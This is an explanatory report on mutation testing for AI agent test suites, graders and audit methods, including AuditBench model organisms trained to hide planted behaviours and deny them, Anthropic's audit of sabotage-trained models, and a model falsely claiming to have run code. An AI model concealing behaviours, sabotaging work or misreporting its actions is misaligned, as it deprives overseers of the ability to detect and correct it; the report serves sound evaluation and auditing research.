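Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, describes a method for building agents that includes a check of how many planted faults the tests notice. One AI coding agent writes tests from a specification, and another edits the new agent's prompt until the new agent passes the tests the editor can see. Another coding agent then receives the finished prompt and a list of faults to introduce, such as allowing actions without identity verification. It writes a faulty version of the prompt, called a mutant, for each fault without seeing any of the tests. A separate probe checks whether the fault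 shows up in the agent's behaviour. If the fault has not shown up after five attempts, Rehan leaves the mutant out of the score.

Rehan tried this on four agents, for customer service, data analysis, incident response and expense claims. Each agent had an original and an updated specification, and Rehan ran three trials of each. Of the 24 trials, 18 produced an agent that passed its visible tests. Overall, 87% of the planned faults took effect. The tests detected all of these working faults for the updated specifications, while the average detection rate for each agent ranged from 86% to 100% for the original ones.

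The tests missed two faults. In one of three trials, the data agent's tests did not detect that it invented figures. In both successful trials of the incident agent, the tests did not detect that it skipped looking up the official procedure. An evaluator could turn both findings directly into new tests, which a coverage percentage usually doesn't allow. A full build of one version of an agent typically cost $2 to $3.

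The scores warrant caution for three reasons. Each agent had only six or seven planned faults, so a single survivor lowers its score by at least 14 points. The specifications also list the planted faults as failures that the tests must detect, so the agent that wrote the tests may have known what to look for. Finally, Rehan acknowledges that leaving out the faults that never took effect may make a suite look better than it is. If those faults, 13% of the total, had all counted as survivors, a perfect score would have become 87%.

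muteval has a cheaper check, which compares the mutant's outputs with the original's on the suite's own test cases. In the example on its project page, the suite kills seven of 21 mutants, or 33%. Eleven of the others are "inert", meaning that their output did not change. Without them, the score is seven out of ten, or 70%. The three survivors include mutants in which the instruction to admit ignorance has been deleted or inverted, and no test checks for that behaviour.

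However, a mutant can be inert on the suite's test cases and still be faulty. Suppose the refund suite contains only t1 and t2, in which every customer is verified. The agent that ignores identity gives the same output as the original in both, so this check would exclude it, and the score would no longer reflect the suite's most serious gap. The probe should therefore use an input from outside the suite, such as a new request from an unverified customer. The scores are also imprecise when there are few mutants. muteval gives 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 55% for the first score and 40% to 89% for the second.

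### Why nobody can recognise every equivalent mutant

If a probe finds no difference, the mutant may be equivalent to the original, or the probe may have used the wrong input. Equivalence is sometimes obvious, as when a mutant swaps the instructions of two agents but the instructions are identical. In other cases, the evaluator has to know facts about the world to recognise it, such as how identity verification works. If customers need an account before they can verify their identity, removing a separate check for an account changes nothing.

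No general method can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent to the original program. Take any computer program X, and suppose a mutant of a refund program handles an order n days old by simulating the first n steps of X and paying improperly if X has finished by then. This mutant is equivalent to the original if and only if X never finishes. A method that recognised every equivalent mutant could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

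Budd and colleagues also conclude that no program can always generate an adequate set of tests, meaning one that kills every mutant that is not equivalent to the original. If such a program existed, anyone could decide whether a mutant was equivalent by running it and the original on those tests and comparing the outputs, which is impossible in general.

A probe can also miss a fault in a language model by chance, if the fault appears in only some runs. A person has to read the surviving mutants, which are the planted changes the suite missed, and judge which ones matter. Zhu and colleagues identify this as a major burden of mutation testing, since a computer can do the rest.

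The score depends on what the report is meant to cover. If the evaluator records only decisions on the four refund cases, the suite detects three of the four faulty agents and misses the one that gives false reasons. The score is 3/4 if the report covers honesty. If it covers only who gets paid, the evaluator can reasonably leave out the missed agent and report 3/3.

### Deciding what counts as a kill

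Rehan counts a mutant as killed if at least one visible test fails. This is the usual rule for ordinary programs, which give the same output every time. The original customer-service agent typically had 47 visible tests. If each test fails by chance 1% of the time, an exact copy of the agent has a 38% chance of failing at least one and being counted as killed.

Many evaluators use a majority rule, in which a mutant counts as killed only if it gives a different result in at least two of three runs of the same test. This removes only some of the noise. If an unmodified agent takes an unusual route through a task in 20% of runs, the rule has a 10% chance of recording a false kill on one test, and about a two-in-three chance of recording at least one across ten tests.

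The same rule can miss serious faults that appear only some of the time. The agent that checks identity nine times out of ten has a 2.8% chance of paying an unverified customer in at least two of three runs. Adding runs makes it even less likely that most of them will include an improper payment, although it makes at least one such payment more likely.

For rare but serious faults, comparing rates makes more sense. If the original makes no forbidden payments in 20 runs and the mutant makes six, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives about a 2% chance of a difference at least this large if the true rates are equal. An evaluator who makes this comparison on many tests needs a stricter threshold, because some differences will appear by chance.

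Developers of mutation tests for neural networks faced the same problem when they planted faults in training code. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same change can look harmful with one random starting point and negligible with another. DeepCrime, a tool the paper describes, therefore repeats training several times and requires both a statistical test and a minimum effect size.

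Harmless mutants serve as a control. An evaluator can run the procedure on exact copies of the system to see how many kills are due to chance. Copies with reworded or reordered instructions can show whether the tests react to wording. muteval reports these rewordings separately and leaves them out of the score, since a good suite should let them survive.

### Changing how agents work together

The evaluator also has to decide what to compare. Shin and Bae describe a range from strong mutation, which compares the outputs of two programs, to weak mutation, which compares their internal states. For agents, the equivalent choice is between comparing final results and comparing the steps that led to them.

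Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, compare three such choices on the ten multi-agent systems from their coverage study. They used 14 operators that change handoffs, tools, restrictions and the agents themselves, and tested 1,084 mutants in 29,601 agent runs. Under their coordination criterion, a test kills a mutant if the set of tools used, blocked calls or handoffs changes. Their outcome criterion is based on whether the agent completes or declines the task, and on the order of its steps. Their safety criterion requires the mutant to succeed in using a tool that the original forbids. They ran each test three times and took the majority result.

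They then scored four suites. The full suite has one test for each of the 403 items on their coverage list. The other three are smaller and stand in for common practice. One imitates a developer's quick checks by covering the agents within two handoffs of the starting point and the tools those agents may use. Another imitates a task-success benchmark. For each agent, it has one test for reaching the agent and, if the agent has tools, one for using a tool. The last is a random tenth of the list.

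| Suite | Coordination (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010 mutants) | Forbidden calls (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's checks | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random tenth | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full list | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Kahani and Bagherzadeh count only mutants that at least one test in the full suite can kill, so the full suite gets a perfect score by definition. This rule also somewhat inflates the other suites' scores. On coordination, it excludes 101 of the 1,084 mutants. If all 101 were real faults, the developer's checks would score 0.65 instead of 0.717. Some may behave the same as the original program, so the true score is probably between the two.

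The results for forbidden calls are the most useful for a safety evaluation. Even the best of the three smaller suites missed 44% of the mutants that could make a forbidden call. For example, a mutant that lets the airline's question-answering agent change seats will usually get the same result as the original on tests that don't ask for a seat change.

These three suites are simplified versions of common practice, not suites that developers wrote, and they differ in number of tests. All the runs used one model, GPT-4.1 mini. The scores are therefore better evidence of which kinds of fault ordinary task tests miss than of how many faults a particular company's suite would miss.

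### What a removed restriction changes

On average, the three smaller suites did worst on removed restrictions. The table shows some results by type of change, using the outcome criterion.

| Planted change | Mutants counted | Developer's checks | Task success | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an agent | 38 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.789 |
| Take away a permitted tool | 62 | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.710 |
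| Make a tool fail | 62 | 0.726 | 0.258 | 0.113 |
| Allow a forbidden tool | 125 | 0.616 | 0.568 | 0.488 |
| Clear an agent's instructions | 37 | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.270 |
| Remove a restriction without allowing the tool | 100 | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.190 |

In the last row's mutants, the agent still cannot use the tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's systems keep separate lists of forbidden and permitted tools, and this operator deletes an entry from the forbidden list without adding one to the permitted list. No forbidden call can succeed, so the safety criterion does not apply to these mutants, and the row does not show that suites miss at least 72% of security holes. A test can mainly detect a change in how the system responds to an attempt to use the tool.

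Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute the low scores to agents rarely trying a forbidden action even after it becomes allowed. That explanation fits the mutants in which the tool becomes available, 49% to 62% of which the suites caught, but not the mutants in which the tool stays unavailable. Much of the difference between the two rows probably arises because removing only the restriction has so little effect.

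An auditor checking whether customers or data are at risk should therefore use the results for forbidden tools that become available, together with the scores for forbidden calls. Removing a restriction could still matter to a developer who wants two independent safeguards, because nothing would then stop a later mistake in the list of permitted tools from taking effect. But the two kinds of mutant are relevant to different questions, and excluding those that remove a restriction raises the outcome score for the developer's checks from 0.725 to about 0.77.

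### Turning survivors into tests

After the evaluator sets aside the equivalent and harmless mutants, each remaining survivor is a fault the suite does not detect. Comparing the survivor's transcripts with the original's shows whether the suite needs a new input to expose the fault or loses the difference later, during recording, grading or averaging.

Bergadano and Gunetti use survivors to build a test set from scratch. Their method finds an alternative program that agrees with the original on all the tests so far, looks for an input where the two differ, and adds that input to the tests. It repeats this until no alternative is left. For the refund agent, an evaluator could start with t1. The agent that ignores identity survives, so the evaluator adds t3. The agent that ignores the date still survives, so the evaluator adds t2.

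A suite built in this way will detect all the mutants that guided it, so its score on those mutants is no longer good evidence. The evaluator needs to measure the improved suite on new mutants that weren't used to write the tests.

### Separating the mutants from one another

A mutation score measures how many mutants the suite can tell from the original, but it doesn't measure whether the suite can tell one fault from another. *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Diversity-aware Mutation Adequacy Criterion* (Shin, Yoo and Bae, 2017) defines this stricter standard, distinguishing adequacy, in terms of which tests kill each mutant.

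Let M be the set of mutants and p the original system. For each mutant m, let k(m) be a list with one entry per test, which is 1 if the test kills m and 0 if it does not. Ordinary mutation adequacy requires k(m) to contain at least one 1 for every mutant. Distinguishing adequacy requires

k(x) ≠ k(y) for every two different members x and y of M ∪ {p}.

The original's list, k(p), is all zeros. The stricter standard requires each mutant's list to differ from it, so a suite that meets this standard also meets the ordinary one.

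The four faulty refund agents can serve as mutants. With the original agent, they make five behaviours and therefore ten pairs. The table shows how many mutants each version of the suite kills, and how many pairs it distinguishes, when it uses all four test cases.

| What the suite reports | Mutants killed | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| Each refund decision | 3 of 4 | 9 of 10 |
| Mean score for the decisions | 3 of 4 | 6 of 10 |
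| Each decision, and whether the agent gives a false reason | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 |
| Mean score, with a false reason counted as a failure | 4 of 4 | 7 of 10 |

The first two versions have the same mutation score, 3/4. Compared case by case, the results merge only one pair, the agent that follows the rule and the one that gives false reasons. Comparing means merges three more pairs, because the agents that ignore identity, ignore the date and decline everything all score 75%. The last version has a perfect mutation score but still merges those three agents, so a suite that detects every mutant may still be unable to identify the fault.

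Shin and colleagues compare only whether each test kills a mutant, which can hide differences that the evaluator has recorded. On t2, for example, the agent that ignores the date pays the customer, while the dishonest agent declines and gives a false reason. Both results differ from the original agent's, so t2 kills both mutants, and comparing kills doesn't distinguish them on this test. When a suite has more than two possible results, the evaluator should compare the results directly, as the table does.

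### When the stricter standard is worth the cost

A company that only wants to stop a faulty update can use the ordinary criterion, holding the update back if any test result is worse than before and investigating later. An auditor who has to report what is wrong needs the stricter criterion, because the shop cannot tell from a mean of 75% what to repair.

Some evidence suggests that the stricter standard also finds more faults. Shin and colleagues tested it on 352 real faults in five Java programs, selecting suites from the developers' own tests. Suites that fully met the stricter standard found 1.33 times as many faults as those that met the ordinary one, but contained 1.56 times as many tests, which may explain much of the gain. *Empirical Evaluation of Mutation-based Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (Shin, Yoo and colleagues, 2017) found that neither standard was consistently better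 for deciding which tests to run first on the same faults. The main reason to use the stricter standard in an audit is therefore that it helps with diagnosis.

Running the tests takes much more time than comparing the results afterwards. In one of Shin and colleagues' examples, with 1,924 mutants and 6,956 tests, the runs took 6,307 seconds, and selecting a suite from the results took 0.186 seconds. The stricter criterion requires more runs because every test must be run on every mutant, whereas under the ordinary criterion the evaluator can stop testing a mutant as soon as one test kills it. With 40 mutants, 100 tests and five runs of each test, the stricter criterion takes 20,000 runs. The ordinary one takes about 2,000 if it takes ten tests on average to kill a mutant.

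Equivalent mutants also become a larger problem, because two mutants can be equivalent to each other as well as to the original. With 40 mutants, an auditor may have to judge as many as 820 pairs instead of 40. The auditor can reduce this work by first grouping the faults that call for the same response. If the shop would withdraw any agent that gives money away, the suite does not have to separate the agent that ignores identity from the one that ignores the date.

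## Testing audit methods on models trained to have hidden behaviours

Deleting a sentence from a prompt produces an agent that ignores identity, but some behaviours are hard to plant with a prompt. For example, an auditor might want to test whether an audit would catch a model that praises everything one company's researchers show it, treats everyone else normally and denies favouring them. A prompt can tell a model to behave like this, but prompted models tend to overdo it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that prompted models showed a planted habit in up to 12.5% of responses where it did not belong, compared with at most 1% for models trained to have the same habits.

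Researchers call a model trained to have a known behaviour a *model organism*, by analogy with the animals biologists breed for experiments. It can serve as a mutant for testing a whole audit method, including the auditor's prompts and tools, the person or model that interprets the evidence, and the final verdict. The audit catches the mutant only if the auditor names the planted behaviour. An ordinary mutation test is less strict, since any difference from the original's result is enough.

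### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They planted 14 behaviours in them, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, withholding help that might harm animals, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

They planted each behaviour in two ways. One was training the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was training the model on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour.

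Many of these models confessed when asked directly, so the team also trained them not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained them only on rewritten replies that reveal nothing. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from good and bad examples, also penalised the original confessions and reduced confessions further. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confession produced 56 models. Each showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

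An investigator agent, which runs on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, then questions each model without being told which behaviour was planted in it. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), the agent makes ten guesses. The run succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess describes the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 runs per tool.

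| Added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the default agent) | the agent writes system prompts and messages | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | the model continues raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | the model continues a reply that begins with chosen words | 51.6% |
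| Petri summaries | the agent reads about conversations that another auditing agent held | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | the tool alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. This accounted for most of the difference in success rates. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, and it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering hurt performance because the steered models often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

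The best result, 58%, is how often the right answer appears anywhere on a list of ten guesses, so a real auditor would still have to investigate the wrong ones. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

### What one success rate hides

Petri is an open-source auditing agent that turns short written instructions into long conversations with the model under test. For AuditBench, it worked from its 106 standard instructions, and the investigator could read summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. Going by the overall rates, an auditor might conclude that Petri is slightly worse than nothing. Two of the behaviours show why that would be a mistake:

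| Planted behaviour | Default agent | With Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds help that might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Both together | 77 of 128 (60%) | 78 of 128 (61%) |

The two approaches have almost identical totals on these two behaviours, but each is much better at finding a different one. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri's long conversations bring out behaviours that single questions often miss. But its standard instructions concentrate on a narrow range of scenarios, mostly opportunities for serious sabotage. Investigators who read the summaries also questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

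As with the steady and erratic models, a single success rate also does not show whether repeating the audit would help. A tool that always finds five of the 14 behaviours and never finds the other nine has a success rate of 36%, and so does a tool that finds each behaviour in 36% of runs. Running the audit again finds more behaviours only with the second tool.

An audit can miss a behaviour at the same stages as any other evaluation. One AuditBench model becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator misread it as flattery, so better prompts would not have helped. With one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the default agent mostly asked the wrong questions and found the behaviour in only one of 16 runs. When given a tool that lists concepts active inside the model, it succeeded in eight,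 because it saw concepts related to regulation and asked about AI policy.

Averaging can lose evidence in audits too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to read the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would achieve this one time in 32.

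The automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost among thousands of transcripts showing milder misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. All three would have stood out on scores alone if compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the result is only weak evidence about models that do hide it.

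### The training method changes the result

AuditBench includes groups of models that have the same 14 hidden behaviours but were trained differently. The average success rate across auditing tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents, followed by supervised fine-tuning to stop them confessing. It was 22.2% on models trained on conversations, followed by KTO for the same purpose.

The best tool, scaffolded text completion, had an overall success rate of 58.0%, which averages two very different results. It succeeded in about 85% of runs on the models trained on documents. Since those are half of the models, its rate on the other half must have been about 31%. A benchmark with only one kind of model would have given one of these figures as the tool's success rate.

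A likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will often reproduce them when asked to continue raw text. The tool then partly detects how the researchers planted the behaviour. Similarly, when the model that gives only praise to Anthropic's researchers was asked to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training conversations. The investigator learned from this what to test.

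Szablewski and colleagues tested this effect more directly by planting three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then tried to find the habits with tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. Results still varied widely between training methods, and the training methods that made a habit easiest to find differed between habits.

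They also trained a fresh model on each original model's outputs alone to pass on its habit. One tool, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, identified the habit in 41.1% of tests on the original models but only 16.3% of tests on the fresh ones. The original training texts may have been stylistically unnatural and left traces that were not passed on to the fresh models. If so, tests on ordinary model organisms overstate how well these tools work.

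Poor training can also make audit methods look worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed 11 earlier papers and found that all of them reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully measured whether the model could still chat normally. Two models can show a behaviour equally often even though one has started repeating itself in ordinary conversation. In 19 of the models with harmless habits, a method that reads likely words from a model's internal activity worked better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damage to a model may therefore hide a behaviour that the method would have found in an undamaged one.

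Training a model to have a hidden behaviour can also change it by accident, and an auditor who notices the accidental change may follow it instead of the planted one. In AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs originally contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been, so the models learned to invent replies from the user. The worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of its responses to a set of test prompts. The AuditBench team found the error, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

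### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Software researchers have debated for two decades whether artificial faults resemble real ones, with the advantage of having large collections of real faults to compare. Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults in five Java programs, along with 230,000 mutants. They compared pairs of test suites that differed only by the test that exposes the fault, to see whether that test also detects mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. Another 10% needed new or stronger kinds of mutant to establish a link, and the remaining 17% had no link to mutants. Mutation scores tracked the detection of real faults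 better than statement coverage did. In 258 of the 480 pairs, the test that exposed the fault did not raise statement coverage.

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) attributed the correlation between mutation scores and fault detection to the size of the test suites, much as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done for coverage. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) summarises the finding as a weak correlation once size is controlled for. Chen and colleagues' objection to fixing the size of a suite applies here as well. Suite size is also not a problem when an evaluator compares two graders on the same tests, because the number of tests cannot explain the difference.

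The two results are compatible because many real faults have mutants that resemble them, while most mutants may resemble no real fault. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one closely linked mutant, but only about 10% of the mutants were closely linked to a fault. A suite could therefore raise its mutation score considerably by catching mutants that have little to do with real faults.

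Mutation scores may still be useful for comparing how well different models write tests, even though they are less reliable for comparing individual test suites. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that, across individual suites written by language models, mutation score was only weakly related to the detection of real bugs. When the study averaged the results for each model and compared suites of five tests, the correlation was 0.695, although it was much weaker for a normalised version of the score.

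Language models can also write more realistic mutants. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models on mutants linked to real bugs and gave the models similar bugs as examples. They measured the mutants' detection rate, which reflects whether tests that reveal a real bug also catch the mutants. On 1,991 other bugs, the rate was 92.6%, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier methods.

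A stricter measure divides the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the bug by √(ab), where a and b are the numbers that fail on each. If a bug fails two tests and a mutant fails those two and six others, the similarity is 2/√16, or 0.5. The new mutants averaged 0.38, up from 0.26 for the better of the earlier methods, so even mutants modelled on real bugs usually behave quite differently from those bugs.

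Even an atypical mutant can reveal a gap in a test suite. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave language models a short program and its tests, and asked for a bug that the tests would miss. On two sets of programming problems, 87.7% and 79.1% of the resulting programs passed those tests but failed a much larger set of tests. When the models could not see the tests, the figures were 12.2% and 23.0%. An evaluator could likewise ask a model for a change to the prompt that all four cases in the refund suite would miss. A mutation score based on such faults would be meaningless, because the model was asked for faults that the suite would miss.

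### What is known for AI models

Researchers have no comparable collection of natural faults in AI models, and some planted faults are weaker than they seem. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had made from Qwen 3 14B. They decided in advance to keep a model only if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. An audit may miss the behaviour in one of the other six because there was little to find, although different prompts might have triggered it. The check does not invalidate AuditBench's main results, which come from the larger Llama models.

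The same study is one of the few to compare planted and natural behaviours. The researchers retrain a small, randomly chosen share of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer retrained parameters to show it openly. This test distinguished all seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen, and five other model organisms from matching controls. Ten common attacks, such as writing the start of the model's reply for it, had failed to distinguish those five from their controls.

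Kane and colleagues then tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that nobody had deliberately given a hidden behaviour. An earlier large search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. Retraining 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much false reporting of having run code as retraining all of them. For the other two behaviours, the figure was 0%. The method therefore gave similar results on planted and natural behaviours, but they tested only a handful of cases and did not establish how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

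### When the weights are closed

An outside auditor can usually only send messages to a company's model and read its replies, through a chat interface or an API. The auditor can't train a hidden behaviour into that model or inspect its internal activity, but can rehearse the audit on open-weight models.

Auditors can test their methods on AuditBench's Llama and Qwen models, which were trained to have hidden behaviours. The auditor should first confirm that each model shows its planted behaviour, then add unmodified models as controls and have someone else hide which is which. The auditor should report a separate count for each behaviour and training method. Even 16 runs leave a lot of uncertainty, because a method that never finds a behaviour in 16 runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 17%.

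The rehearsal should use only the tools that will be available in the real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues designed their default agent to have roughly the access that most APIs provide. The three best tools need more access because they require the model to continue raw text, write the user's messages or continue a reply that the auditor has begun. For many outside auditors, the default agent's 35.5% is therefore more relevant than 58.0%.

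If the audit cannot find a behaviour in an open model that clearly has it, a clean result on the closed model is little reason to think the behaviour is absent. Success on the open model is weaker evidence about how well the audit will work on the closed model, which may be larger, better at concealment and trained very differently. The ranking of audit tools may not transfer either. Szablewski and colleagues found that changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods made a behaviour easiest to find.

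Even if these success rates did transfer, an audit that found nothing would only modestly reduce the probability of a hidden behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular hidden behaviour, runs one audit with a 35.5% chance of finding it if it is present, and correctly rules out all ten guesses. The probability falls to 6.7%. With the 22.2% success rate from the hardest AuditBench models, it falls only to 8.0%.

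The company can run a much closer test by planting behaviours in a copy of the closed model itself, as Anthropic did with its saboteurs. An outside auditor can ask for access to a mix of altered and unaltered copies and audit them before learning which behaviours the company planted.

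## Making graders and records fine enough

When the transcripts of two systems differ but their results match, new test inputs will not help. The evaluator has to record more of each run or grade it more finely. Both take more work, and labels can also be too fine, because finer labels are harder to apply consistently and each covers fewer runs.

### Four repairs and their costs

| Repair | Example for the refund agent | Main cost |
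|---|---|---|
| Split a label | divide "no refund" into "refused", "unable" and "wrong decision" | people and graders have to agree on the new labels |
| Record more | store every tool call and the reason given to the customer | repeating any runs that did not store this |
| Grade the process | check that the agent verified identity before paying | failing agents that take another acceptable route |
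| Add a grader | compare the agent's stated reason with the order record | another grader to test, and more false alarms |

Labels in a single list tend to overlap. For example, a model can refuse half of a harmful request and get the other half wrong, which fits "refused", "wrong" and "partly complied". Graders can avoid this by answering separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model declined any part of the request, whether it attempted any part, and whether what it attempted was correct. For the first two questions, the answers are yes and no if the model refuses outright, yes to both if it partly complies, and no to both if it says it does not know how.

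Grading the process catches an agent that pays without checking identity, even when the customer happens to be entitled to the money. But it can also enforce one particular route. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where an agent should verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm eligibility before paying. A rule that required these steps in order caught all 50 runs in which the agent had skipped the policy, and raised no false alarms on 100 correct scripted runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had passed the desk's eight other rules. Those flags are correct if the order of the steps matters to the shop; otherwise, the rule fails more than half of the agent's acceptable runs.

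### When another grader adds anything

Two graders can separate behaviours together that each of them merges alone. Suppose the shop has two graders, each of which gives one yes-or-no verdict on an agent after reading all four test cases:

| Behaviour | Grader A: did it ever pay someone it should not have? | Grader B: did it ever withhold a refund that was due, or give a false reason? |
|---|---|---|
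| Follows the rule | no | no |
| Ignores identity | yes | no |
| Ignores the date | yes | no |
| Declines everything | no | yes |
| Gives a false reason | no | yes |

Used alone, each grader gives the rule-following agent the same verdict as two faulty agents. Combining the two verdicts separates it from all the faulty agents and sorts the five behaviours into three classes instead of two.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that adding an observer to a group helps if and only if the new observer separates a pair of things that no existing observer separates, because a group separates two things if at least one of its members does. In the paper's example, there are 20 worked solutions, one for each combination of valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge that reads only the answer sorts them into ten classes, and an observer that reads only the reasoning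 sorts them into two, so together they distinguish all 20.

The rule excludes some graders that look useful. For example, a Grader C could check whether the agent made any mistake. Used alone, C would do better than A or B, because it separates the rule-following agent from all four faulty ones. Adding it to A and B would contribute nothing, since they already separate every pair that C does. Adding a much narrower grader, which checks only whether the agent paid an unverified customer, would raise the number of classes to four.

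The evaluator also has to report the verdicts separately. If an agent passes only when A and B both approve, the four faulty agents all get the same "fail".

Asking the same grader again is a common way to get a second opinion, but under Mahran's rule it adds no new distinctions, because every copy merges the same pairs. Mohammadi's results fit this rule. A language model caught 85.7% of planted faults when it judged each run once, and 84.3% when the verdict was a majority vote over three of its judgments. Mahran assumes that a grader always gives the same mark to the same record, so voting may still make an erratic grader more consistent.

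A second record is most useful when the system under test cannot write it. A grader that reads only an agent's stated reasons can't tell whether the agent checked someone's identity or only claimed to. A tool log shows whether the check happened, if the agent cannot edit the log. Mahran shows that a model in control of one source can hide only what all the other sources miss, provided that the evaluator compares the sources for contradictions and the model's changes to its own source do not affect the others.

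### Altering what the grader reads

A grader may receive the evidence and still not use it. To test for this, the evaluator can take a run whose correct mark is known, decide whether a particular edit to the transcript should change that mark, and then make the edit and grade the run again. For example, the mark should change if the identity check before a refund is deleted, but not if the confirmation message is reworded. The test needs both kinds of edit, because a grader that fails every run would pass a test made only of faults.

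The right alterations depend on the grader. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes a system that reads a grader's specification, works out which abilities the grader needs, and derives alterations for each. It then checks that every altered case contains the intended change and that the expected effect on the score follows from that change.

Mohammadi's support desk produces such pairs automatically. A script generates a correct run, then an injector edits one step and replays the calls, so each faulty run has a correct "parent". The test set has 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones. Mohammadi measures paired discrimination, which is the rate at which a judge flags the faulty runs minus the rate at which it flags their parents. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags both equally often scores 0.

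| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, reads the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 8B model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

(14B and 8B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.) The 8B model catches the most faults of any judge in the table, but it also flags every correct run. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge cannot detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the kind, but it flagged their parent runs just as often.

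The step-checking judge read every step but still missed some faults. It caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. In another 50 runs, the injector added one of four invented promises to the reply. The judge caught one of these promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. An evaluator who saw only the overall 86% would not know that the judge almost always missed three of the four promises. The instructions also affected the results. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination on the unchanged-reply faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

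These are small models judging a scripted agent, so the rates are weak evidence about a current frontier model. But any model that read only the reply would lack the same information.

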